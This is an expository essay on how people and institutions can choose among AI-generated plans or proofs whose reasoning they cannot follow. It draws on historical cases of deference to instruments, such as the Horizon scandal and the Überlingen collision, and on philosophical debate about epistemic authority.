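# Choosing among options generated by AI systems when people cannot follow the reasoning

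## The problem of choosing among options one cannot assess

Choosing among options generated by artificial intelligence (AI) is a problem in decision-making and AI governance. It arises when an AI system produces proofs, designs, plans or policies faster than people can examine them, or by reasoning that experts in the field cannot follow, and someone must still choose one.

Suppose a water board, the public body that looks after the dykes, pumps and drainage of a stretch of lowland, has to rebuild its flood defences for the rest of the century. It has money for one scheme, and most of the work would be very costly to undo. The board's engineers give an AI system their maps, soil surveys, river records and budget. The system simulates a very large number of plans and returns 100. Some raise the dykes along the whole river. Others set aside farmland to take the water in a bad year, move a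 village, or rely on pumps and movable gates. Each plan comes with drawings, a price and a forecast of the flood damage that would still occur. The engineers can check the price and whether a pump of the stated size exists. They cannot follow the modelling behind the damage forecasts, which are most of what separates a good plan from a bad one. The board's elected members understand the modelling even less, and under the board's rules, building starts when the chair signs.

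Each of the 100 plans is an *option*, meaning any plan, proof, design or policy that someone could adopt. Together they are the *menu*, the set of options that reaches the chooser. The *chooser* is the person, body or machine that picks one option from the menu. The engineers, the elected members and the AI system itself are all candidates, and nobody has yet settled who should choose. The chair is an *approver*, a person whose consent a picked option needs before it takes effect. The modelling is *opaque reasoning*, which is reasoning that the people concerned cannot follow, whatever the cause.

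### Five steps and who takes them

A decision of this sort has five steps: setting the aim, generating options, assessing them against the aim, picking one, and approving it. A person sets the aim, but a different person or AI system can take each of the other steps, so it isn't useful to ask whether the people or the machine decides.

Suppose the engineers told the system to keep expected damage, counted in money, as low as the budget allows. That goal, which the chair had no part in setting, already favours the expensive town over cheap farmland. The system then generated the plans and assessed them using its own damage forecasts. The engineers sorted the plans by forecast in a spreadsheet and passed on the top one. The chair reads a summary and signs. She can refuse, and that power matters, but she would then receive the second plan from the same spreadsheet, scored by the same model.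 She has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but very little real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

The early steps matter so much because each one limits what the next can do. Even a careful chooser cannot pick a plan that moves the village if none of the 100 plans does. And if the model underestimates the damage for every plan that uses movable gates, a careful chooser who relies on its forecasts will tend to pick one of those plans.

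People can also hand over a step in two ways, which are easy to confuse. *Deference* is accepting another's judgement without having grounds of one's own, as the engineers do if they take the damage forecasts as given. *Delegation* is giving another the power to decide, within limits that one sets. The board would be delegating if it let the system pick any plan below a certain price. It can defer without delegating if it believes every forecast but chooses a plan with a slightly worse forecast because that plan spares the village.

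### Why the engineers cannot follow the reasoning

The engineers may be unable to follow the modelling because it is too long, runs too fast, uses concepts they do not have, or has not been disclosed by the supplier. The board needs to know which, since a remedy for one does little for the others. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, made this argument about systems that sort and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. She distinguished opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the scale and character of machine-learning algorithms. Technical illiteracy, in her sense, is more a problem for the board's elected members than for its engineers. Her category of scale and character covers several difficulties that the engineers should distinguish.

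Non-disclosure is the simplest of the four. The supplier treats the model as a trade secret, or the system delivers a plan without the reasoning behind it. A contract clause requiring disclosure might help, but more time or cleverer engineers would not. Even if the supplier discloses the model, it may be millions of lines long, which is too much for the board to check.

Reasoning can be too long for people to follow even when every step is easy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts that Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of "epistemic opacity" to philosophy in 2004, for computer simulations with far too many steps for anyone to inspect most of them directly. Nobody has to grasp the whole, so it helps to divide the steps among many readers, inspect a sample, or have a simple program check them all, as mathematicians can do with some AI-written proofs.

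Speed can make a system's reasoning hard to follow even when complexity does not, though the literature tends to mention the two together. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) describes someone who stops a simulation midway and cannot tell what the earlier states were, reconstruct the run up to that point, or predict what comes next. A full record of the run would solve part of this problem. While the board is still choosing a plan, it can wait a month for the engineers to replay the log at reading pace, so speed alone does little harm. But if the board builds the gates and lets the same system open and close them during a storm, no one can follow the log in real time, so the board has to limit beforehand what the system may do.

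Humphreys also gave a stricter definition, on which a process is "essentially" opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know everything relevant about the process. This is a high bar, and whether a process meets it depends on the person. The engineers' case may fall well short, because their difficulty may be one that time, training or a court order would remove. Some of their difficulty also arises without AI. Climate models, which are written by people and are closely related to flood models, are partly opaque to their own users and developers, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. The developers are unsure why the simulation works, and not only because it has many steps.

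### AlphaZero and unfamiliar concepts

Reasoning in unfamiliar concepts is the hardest of the four to picture, and the best-known example comes from chess. *The Metamorphosis*, an essay in The Atlantic (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2019), bases its argument on AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind. The developers gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. It trained by playing against itself, and in less than 24 hours it was stronger than any grandmaster or earlier program. Some of its moves struck experts as counterintuitive or plainly wrong.

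The essay asked how a program could invent a new approach to chess after so short a time, and what "reality" the program had explored. It expected comparable discoveries in other fields, nearly all of which people would struggle to understand. AI systems, it said, have trouble, "perhaps inherently", teaching or explaining how they reach their solutions and why those solutions are better. People therefore have to interpret the solutions themselves, as they did with the cryptic messages of the oracle at Delphi.

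The comparison with Delphi only partly fits the water board, because the oracle's messages were obscure. The 100 plans state clearly where the dyke goes and how high it stands, but the board has no reason to think one plan better than another. Flood defences are also harder to judge than chess moves. People could tell from the results of AlphaZero's games that its moves were good, even if they didn't understand them, whereas it may be fifty years before a storm tests a dyke.

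There is now some evidence against "perhaps inherently". In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that human games seemed to lack. They kept the ones that a second AI program could learn from and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

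These are small numbers, with 36 to 48 puzzles per player. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. One grandmaster appears not to have learnt a concept, and players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that humans can never learn such concepts. It makes teaching the obvious thing to try, though I would not expect teaching to help the water board much.

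 The pupils were among the strongest players alive, and the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable.

One response Kissinger and colleagues discussed was to require people to take part in high-stakes pattern recognition, such as reading X-rays. Such a rule does not specify which of the five steps the person takes part in.

### How people and AI systems divide the steps today

*Atria Dawn* (September 2026) describes how Guo, Gui and colleagues built a language model for research and engineering with the help of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. They analysed 769 task records from 56 people on the project. For participants who did the work rather than managed it, they recorded separately who proposed an option and who selected it. Across 567 choices of method or parameters, the most common pattern was for AI to propose an option and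 a human to select it, at 55.4%. People made the final choice in 85.5% of cases and AI in 9.2%. For goals and scope, people made 93.4% of the final choices, and AI systems proposed options much less often.

People on this project largely kept the work of setting aims and choosing among options, and left much of the generating to AI. The categories don't show whether people assessed the options. A researcher who compared six methods on their merits and one who accepted the only method on offer could both count as "human selects". In the same records, of 627 main AI outputs whose fate the team knew, the team declined to adopt only 1.0%. But 56.5% were substantively revised, mostly by the agent after a person had commented, which looks like more than rubber-stamping. These researchers could also run an experiment and look at the score, which the water board cannot do with a flood.

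The developers surveyed their own project, and participants reported for themselves who did what. People whose job is to direct agents have some reason to see themselves as directing. They may also misremember which ideas were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence on each. A chatbot helped at one stage, both or neither. A week later, participants had to say where each idea came from. They answered correctly 92.4% of the time for ideas they had thought up and written up alone, but only 37.7% of the time when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. That is worse than tossing a coin, because they mostly claimed the idea as their own. Their confidence fell only from 85 to 80 on a 100-point scale.

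In the reverse case, where a person had the idea and a chatbot wrote the sentence, accuracy was 64.0%, and people erred by giving the chatbot too much credit. This may be closer to a project in which agents write nearly all the code. The Atria Dawn figures on who proposed what could therefore be off in either direction. People may find it easier to remember who made the final choice, but Zindulka and colleagues did not test that. The survey is fair evidence that these researchers regarded the choice of method as theirs, but weaker evidence of how much they controlled.

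Transcripts don't rely on people's memories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This too is a company studying its own product, with an AI model as the judge. Still, much of the gap between that 20% and the 85.5% in the Atria Dawn survey is probably due to what each method counts. A survey records the choices people noticed making, while a transcript also includes those the agent made as it worked. While producing its 100 plans, the water board's system would make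 many choices that the menu would not show, such as which storms to simulate and what price to put on a flooded field.

The amount of agent work behind each human instruction can grow quickly. In logs from 22 Atria Dawn participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September 2026. Guo and colleagues concluded that the researchers had kept their authority, but that each decision now rested on more agent work than one person can closely inspect. They feared that people might become reviewers who can only say "yes". Many of the researchers had already set their agents to skip requests for permission because it was convenient and kept long runs from stalling, although nobody had made it a policy to give the agents that much freedom.

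## What happened when people deferred to instruments before

People acted on answers they could not follow long before researchers let AI agents run without asking permission. In the five cases below, the answers came from oracles and lots, statistical formulas, computer proofs, a collision alarm and an accounting system. The account of each case covers what people deferred to, what they could check, who could overrule the answer, and how it turned out.

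### Oracles and lots

E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist, lived among the Azande of what is now South Sudan in the late 1920s. He described their poison oracle in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). For example, a man who suspected his wife of adultery had an operator give poison to a young chicken, and told the poison to kill the bird if the suspicion was true. He then repeated the test on a second bird, telling the poison to kill it if the suspicion was false. The result counted only if one bird died and the other lived.

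The Azande could therefore check whether the oracle's answers were consistent, but not whether they were correct. When events contradicted a verdict, they could say that someone had gathered the wrong plant, broken a taboo or interfered by witchcraft. None of these explanations cast doubt on oracles in general. A prince's oracle could overrule a commoner's, and nobody could appeal its verdict.

Testing a second bird also makes "guilty" and "innocent" come out equally often, whatever the strength of the poison, provided the birds are equally sturdy and get equal doses. Suppose the poison kills 70% of birds. The first bird dies and the second survives in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of trials. The first survives and the second dies in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. The remaining 58% give no verdict. The mathematician John von Neumann published the same trick in 1951 for getting fair results from a biased coin.

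So the oracle's answers may have been close to tosses of a fair coin, and how useful that is depends on the question. Evans-Pritchard ran his household by the oracle and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew. Many household decisions are between options that are about equally good, or that nobody can tell apart, and a coin toss settles them. But a court that decided cases by a fair coin would convict half of the innocent people who received a verdict.

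Some scholars have argued that divination is useful because it is random, whatever its users believe. Omar Khayyam Moore, a sociologist, made this case in 1957 about the Naskapi, hunters in Labrador who held a caribou's shoulder blade over a fire and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Hunters who return to the places where they last succeeded will deplete them, and the caribou may learn to stay away. The cracks do not depend on where earlier hunts succeeded. Michael Dove, an anthropologist, later made a similar argument about Kantu' farmers in Borneo, who choose forest plots by bird omens. In his view, the omens spread the plots over different kinds of land, which protects the farmers when the weather ruins the crops on one kind.

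Moore's argument is plausible, but he had no hunting records to test it against. It also depends on people's readings of the cracks being random, and a hunter who prefers one valley may well read the cracks as pointing there.

Drawing lots is easier to assess because nobody has to interpret the result. The Athenians of the fifth and fourth centuries BC filled their council and most public offices by lot. Citizens could watch the draw. They also questioned each winner before he took office and audited him when he left, so they never relied on the lot alone. But they elected their generals, presumably because a bad general could lose a war before any audit.

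The comparison with AI systems fails on the feature that Moore praised. A fair lot favours nobody, though it contains no information about which option is better. An AI system's ranking may contain a good deal of information but also a consistent bias. If the flood model undervalues farmland, it will do so in all 100 plans, and the errors will not cancel out.

### Statistical formulas against clinicians

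In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of predicting what a person would do, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a patient recover. In one, a clinician studied the case and formed a judgement. In the other, a formula combined a few recorded facts by a fixed rule, such as adding points for age and previous convictions. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one.

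Robert Holt, another psychologist, objected that many of the comparisons were unfair because the clinicians had to predict unfamiliar outcomes from information they had not chosen. But the result held up as studies accumulated. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared people's predictions about human health and behaviour with those of a formula, table or program. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

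The clinicians' experience made little difference to the comparison. Interviewing the person made them compare less favorably, though most clinicians would expect it to give them an advantage.

The average gap is modest, and in a large share of the studies an expert who ignored the formula would have lost very little accuracy. The formula was also much cheaper. In the 1960s, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 judges personality-test results from 861 psychiatric patients and asked them to classify each patient as psychotic or neurotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best judge was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

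Meehl did allow for overruling the formula. Suppose it predicts with 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because it does not account for the broken leg, which plainly matters. But a clinician who is allowed to overrule the formula has to tell a fact like this from a hunch. Meehl thought that such facts were rare and that clinicians believed they had found one far too often. Other people can confirm that a leg is broken, and nobody disputes its effect on cinema-going, but few of the reasons clinicians give for departing from a formula are that clear.

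This is the strongest precedent for deferring to a machine without being convinced by its reasoning, and it depended on conditions that the water board lacks. The predicted events happened soon enough and often enough for researchers to check whose predictions were right. The formulas were short, so anyone could see what went into them. They also predicted a fixed outcome for people much like those in the records. When an AI system designs a new type of flood gate, its records don't cover gates of that type, and the forecast for that gate is the one that most needs checking.

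### Two computer proofs

Mathematicians can't check a proof against a later event, such as a storm or a relapse, so they needed other grounds for deciding whether to trust a computer. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof using a computer in 1976.

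They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed, largely by hand, that the smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked the list and showed that any map containing one of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist, so no map needs five colours. The computer took about 1,200 hours, and no person could repeat its work by hand.

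In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He held that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and check it step by step. He imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars who revere a genius called Simon. At first they follow Simon's proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and they begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own work. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" was the same kind of step. In his view, we may have good reasons to trust the computer, but they come from experience, as with a laboratory instrument, so the theorem is not known by reasoning alone.

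Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that we need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. This seems right, but Tymoczko's practical worry remains, because if nobody can survey a proof, something else has to check it. A proof that people can read may also be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the same theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The errors that readers later found in Appel and Haken's work were in the part done by hand.

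Confidence in the four-color theorem grew as other people proved it in other ways. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to read the original proof, gave up, and produced their own, which used 633 arrangements instead of nearly 2,000 but still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, finished a version in which a program called Coq checked every step against the rules of logic, including those that people had previously done by hand.

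In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no way of packing equal balls fills more space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That pyramid fills about 74% of the space. The proof had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned twelve referees to check it. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it, and that they had run out of energy. The journal published the text in 2005 anyway.

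Hales had by then started a project to have software check the whole proof. A sizeable team finished the work in August 2014, after more than ten years. The final checking relied on proof assistants, which accept a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a few basic rules. People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed what Kepler meant, and to trust the small core of software that applies the rules, but this left far less to check than the three gigabytes.

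Both proofs turned out well, and nobody had to take either on authority permanently. Any mathematician could challenge a step, and there was no deadline. The same kind of check now works for many proofs written by AI systems, but it is not enough for flood plans. Kepler's conjecture had one fixed meaning before anyone tried to prove it. A formal check of a flood plan could show that the damage forecast follows from the model, but not that the model describes the river or that the board was right to count damage in money.

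### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, the crews of a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane had less than a minute to decide whom to believe. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet above southern Germany, on paths that crossed near Überlingen. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

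Seven seconds later, the warning systems in both cockpits issued instructions. The system, known as TCAS, detects other aircraft by their radio signals, without relying on controllers on the ground. When two aircraft get too close, their units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one climbs while the other descends. The Tupolev's unit displayed an instruction to climb and the Boeing's an instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, 43 seconds after the controller first spoke. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

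If both crews had obeyed the machines, the aircraft would very probably have passed clear of each other. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended roughly 1,100 feet, slightly more than the vertical separation that controllers normally aim for. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the machine and the other obeyed the controller. A pilot could not solve this by judging which source was more reliable, because the right choice depended on what the other crew was doing.

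In 2004, the German accident investigators called the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, while other guidance told pilots to follow TCAS. Before the accident, in January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

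In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation rules, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS order. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. There were good reasons to give TCAS priority, because its units update faster than a controller's radar picture and coordinate with each other, but could not coordinate with the controller.

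TCAS deals with one narrow problem that has a few possible solutions, and engineers had tested it on a very large number of simulated encounters. Few AI systems that write plans or policies have been tested as thoroughly, and systems from different suppliers have no agreed signal to keep them from working against each other. "Obey the machine" might be a suitable rule for the water board's gates during a storm, if the system controlling them had a similar test record, but the choice among the 100 plans is less urgent.

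### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran many of the branches, had to make up the difference if they held less cash than Horizon showed. The Post Office also prosecuted many of them for theft and fraud based on Horizon's totals (Computer Weekly, *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?*). About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

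The courts deferred to Horizon partly because the law required it. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was working properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the House of Lords, explained this rule in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

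The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 1997 that the section served "no useful purpose". Without it, courts would presume that a machine had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The commission did not expect this to burden defendants much, but Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that in practice it reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office had told the commission in a 1995 letter, quoted in Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, that prosecuting would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate.

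In principle, a defendant could rebut Horizon's figures by producing evidence of a fault. A subpostmaster could count the cash and confirm that it fell short of Horizon's total, but the bugs left no trace that she could see from her counter. To learn why the figures differed, she needed records and expertise that the Post Office and Fujitsu had and she did not. It took a large group action to overcome this obstacle. In December 2019, twenty years after the prosecutions began, Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have produced apparent shortfalls.

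It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the presumption. Computer Weekly blames the Post Office employees and lawyers who ran the prosecutions, some of whom manipulated evidence. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge in the hope of avoiding prison, so no court tested the figures in their cases. A stricter rule of evidence would not have stopped prosecutors from hiding what they knew, but it would have required them to present evidence that Horizon worked, which might have exposed the known faults much earlier.

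Overturning convictions case by case proved too slow, so Parliament passed a statute in 2024 that quashed convictions directly. By October 2025 officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people with quashed convictions, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). By the end of September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.7 billion in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

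The presumption is still in force. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on it, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. In March she proposed a milder version that would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals. According to the debate on Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had met the minister and believed that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also cited a letter in which she described France, Germany and India as stricter about computer evidence, and said that their criminal courts still functioned.

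The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) and *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) include no item on computer evidence. At the June meeting the committee agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges make. The presumption about computers is also common law, so new rules might give defendants a better chance to challenge it without being able to abolish it.

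Convictions linked to Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran on single computers, are also in dispute. An independent review body investigated the cases and referred them to the Court of Appeal, but the Post Office is opposing the appeals, saying the prosecutions may have rested on other evidence. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the chair of the advisory board on Horizon compensation called the conflict of interest "blatant".

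Horizon was ordinary software, so its lessons apply only partly to AI. A bug makes an accounting program do something it was not meant to do, and an expert with the code and logs can in principle find the bug and show it to a court. An AI model can give a wrong answer without having a bug, and its developers may be unable to explain why. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in law enforcement, suggested separate levels of scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, partly automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Access to the system would still matter under any such scheme. In the March debate (Parallel Parliament), Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

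### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

Several of these cases are famous because they ended badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often deference fails. They do suggest looking for four conditions that recur: feedback on whether the answers are right, a check that does not depend on the instrument, a rule agreed in advance about who overrules whom, and a way for the people affected to contest the result.

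Feedback helped the statistical formulas more than anything else did, but Horizon had feedback too. Subpostmasters across the country reported shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office treated each report as evidence about the subpostmaster when it should have treated it as evidence about Horizon, much as the Azande blamed a failed verdict on a broken taboo. Feedback helps only if somebody decides beforehand what result would count against the instrument. For the water board, this means writing down how far off a forecast can be before the engineers stop relying on the model.

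The computer proofs did well without feedback of this kind because they had independent checks. A check needs to be independent of the errors it is meant to catch. The Azande checked the oracle's answer with a second bird, but two birds that agreed were no better evidence than one, since neither bird's death had anything to do with adultery. Gonthier's check of the four-colour theorem was much better evidence, because an error in the original programs could not have carried over into it. If the board runs the same flood model twice and gets the same ranking, the second run adds no evidence that the ranking is right, because any error in the model affects both runs.

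A rule about which source of advice takes priority can prevent a disaster even when both sources are reasonably good, as it could have over Überlingen. But the rule does not improve the advice. The Azande had a clear rule that the prince's oracle was final, which made verdicts no better than a coin toss legally binding. Clinicians using formulas need a different rule from pilots, one that states which facts, such as a broken leg, justify overruling the formula, because clinicians who can overrule it without limit lose much of the accuracy it adds.

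The right to contest an instrument's answer matters most when the answer can harm particular people. The proof of Kepler's conjecture put nobody at risk of prison, and any mathematician who doubted it could look for the error. The subpostmasters had a right to object but no access to the records, and the organisation accusing them controlled much of the evidence. The people in the board's village would be in a similar position if the supplier kept its model secret and the engineers who chose the plan also heard the complaints. To contest the plan, they would need to see the model's assumptions and have somebody else hear their complaints before the village is gone.

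## When it is justified to defer to a better judge

The question of how much flood damage a plan would leave has a right answer, even if nobody learns it for fifty years. If an AI system answers such questions better than the engineers do, the engineers seem to have a simple reason to accept its answers. Whether a village is worth more than the money saved by flooding it is a moral question, and deferring to a machine on moral questions raises further problems. But even on questions of fact, philosophers disagree about whether people who defer should set their own evidence aside or add the better judge's answer to it.

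### Raz on authority and Zagzebski on belief

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer was the normal justification thesis, which he set out at length in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under this thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

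Suppose a flood warden orders a farmer to move his cattle. The farmer already has a reason to move them whenever the river is about to flood the field. On Raz's thesis, the warden has authority over him in this matter if he would act on that reason more reliably by obeying her than by watching the river himself.

Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace some of the person's own reasons rather than be added to them. The warden has already looked at the river, so if the farmer weighs her order alongside his own reading of it, he counts the river twice, and on some nights he will go by his own reading and lose the cattle. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* recounts the example Raz used to defend this claim. You have to decide whether to sell some shares, and all you know about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more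 often than you do. If you give her advice a lot of weight but sometimes let your own opinion outweigh it, you will do better than you would alone but worse than she does. You can match her only if you always follow her advice.

Linda Zagzebski extended this from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). According to her summary in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces my other reasons on the question. I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. In a second version, I judge instead whether a belief I take from them is more likely to survive my own later reflection than one I work out myself.

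Some critics, though, think the difference between beliefs and orders matters. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, points out that people give orders so that others will have different reasons to act, while nobody holds a belief for that purpose. If I copy my neighbour's gardening because she is good at it, I am not obeying her. Keren adds that a law can create a new reason, such as a reason to drive on the left, but an expert can only pass on good reasons that she already has. If the flood model has no good basis for a forecast, the board does not acquire one by believing the forecast.

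Keren also objects that a better judge may still be a bad one. Suppose the engineers' damage forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of ten and the model's by a factor of five. The board would not be justified in believing the model's figure. But the board might still be right to use that figure to choose a plan if it has to decide now and has nothing better, so the standard for acting on a forecast can be lower than the standard for believing it.

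### From human authorities to AI systems

The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". Bell (2026) recounts in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald noticed people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony, and revised the definition of an authority to include them. Bell doubts that new definitions help much with practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to believe when they disagree. He would treat an AI system as if it were a human witness and ask where the comparison holds. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further, denying that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions.

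The water board does not need to settle whether an AI system counts as an "authority" before deferring to it. A sailor would be foolish to ignore a good barometer, even though a barometer has no expertise.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks how much of their own evidence people should keep when they consult an AI system. He calls the view that the machine's verdict should replace the user's own reasons "AI preemptionism", and he thinks the standard objections to replacement are stronger for machines than for people. A machine with an excellent record can look infallible, so a user may assume it has already accounted for whatever she knows. If it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning is left with none. People who get most of their information through AI systems may also find it hard to notice when those systems have misled them.

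Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the machine's verdict is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He would have the user withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors
- a person or system of comparable reliability disagrees
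- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

That last step brings Lange closer to his opponents than the name of his view suggests, because an engineer who is in none of the four situations would act exactly as a preemptionist would. From the other side, Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends replacement but accepts that people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, rejects both policies as general rules. The remaining dispute is largely about how many exceptions to allow, and some arithmetic helps with that.

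### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the engineer and the AI system each judge whether an old stretch of dyke would hold if the board raised it by a metre. On questions like this, the system is right 90% of the time and the engineer 70%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The middle column of the table gives the results for 1,000 such questions.

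| Result | Engineer right 70% of the time | Engineer right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 855 |
| Only the machine right | 270 | 45 |
| Only the engineer right | 70 | 95 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 5 |

The engineer and the machine disagree on 340 questions, and the machine is right on 270 of those, or 79%. This supports Raz's view. The engineer is right 900 times if she always sides with the machine, but about 860 times if she sides with herself in a random fifth of their disagreements.

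An engineer who weighs the two judgements correctly would also side with the machine every time. The odds that the machine is right are 9 to 1 and the odds that she is right are 7 to 3, so her opinion never outweighs the machine's, but it should change how sure she is. When they disagree, she should be 79% sure of the machine's answer. When they agree, she should be 95% sure, because they are right on 630 of the 660 questions on which they agree. If she ignored her own judgement, she would be 90% sure in both cases. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) objected that replacing one's own judgement with the authority's gives problematic results, especially when the two already agree. Being only 90% sure when she should be 95% sure is one such result.

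Her confidence matters because the board can do more than say yes or no. Keren notes that in Raz's example there is no third option, since putting off the decision has the same effect as deciding not to sell. Someone deciding what to believe, however, can suspend judgement. If the engineer answers only when she and the machine agree, she gets 30 questions out of 1,000 wrong, compared with 100 for the machine alone, but she leaves 340 unanswered.

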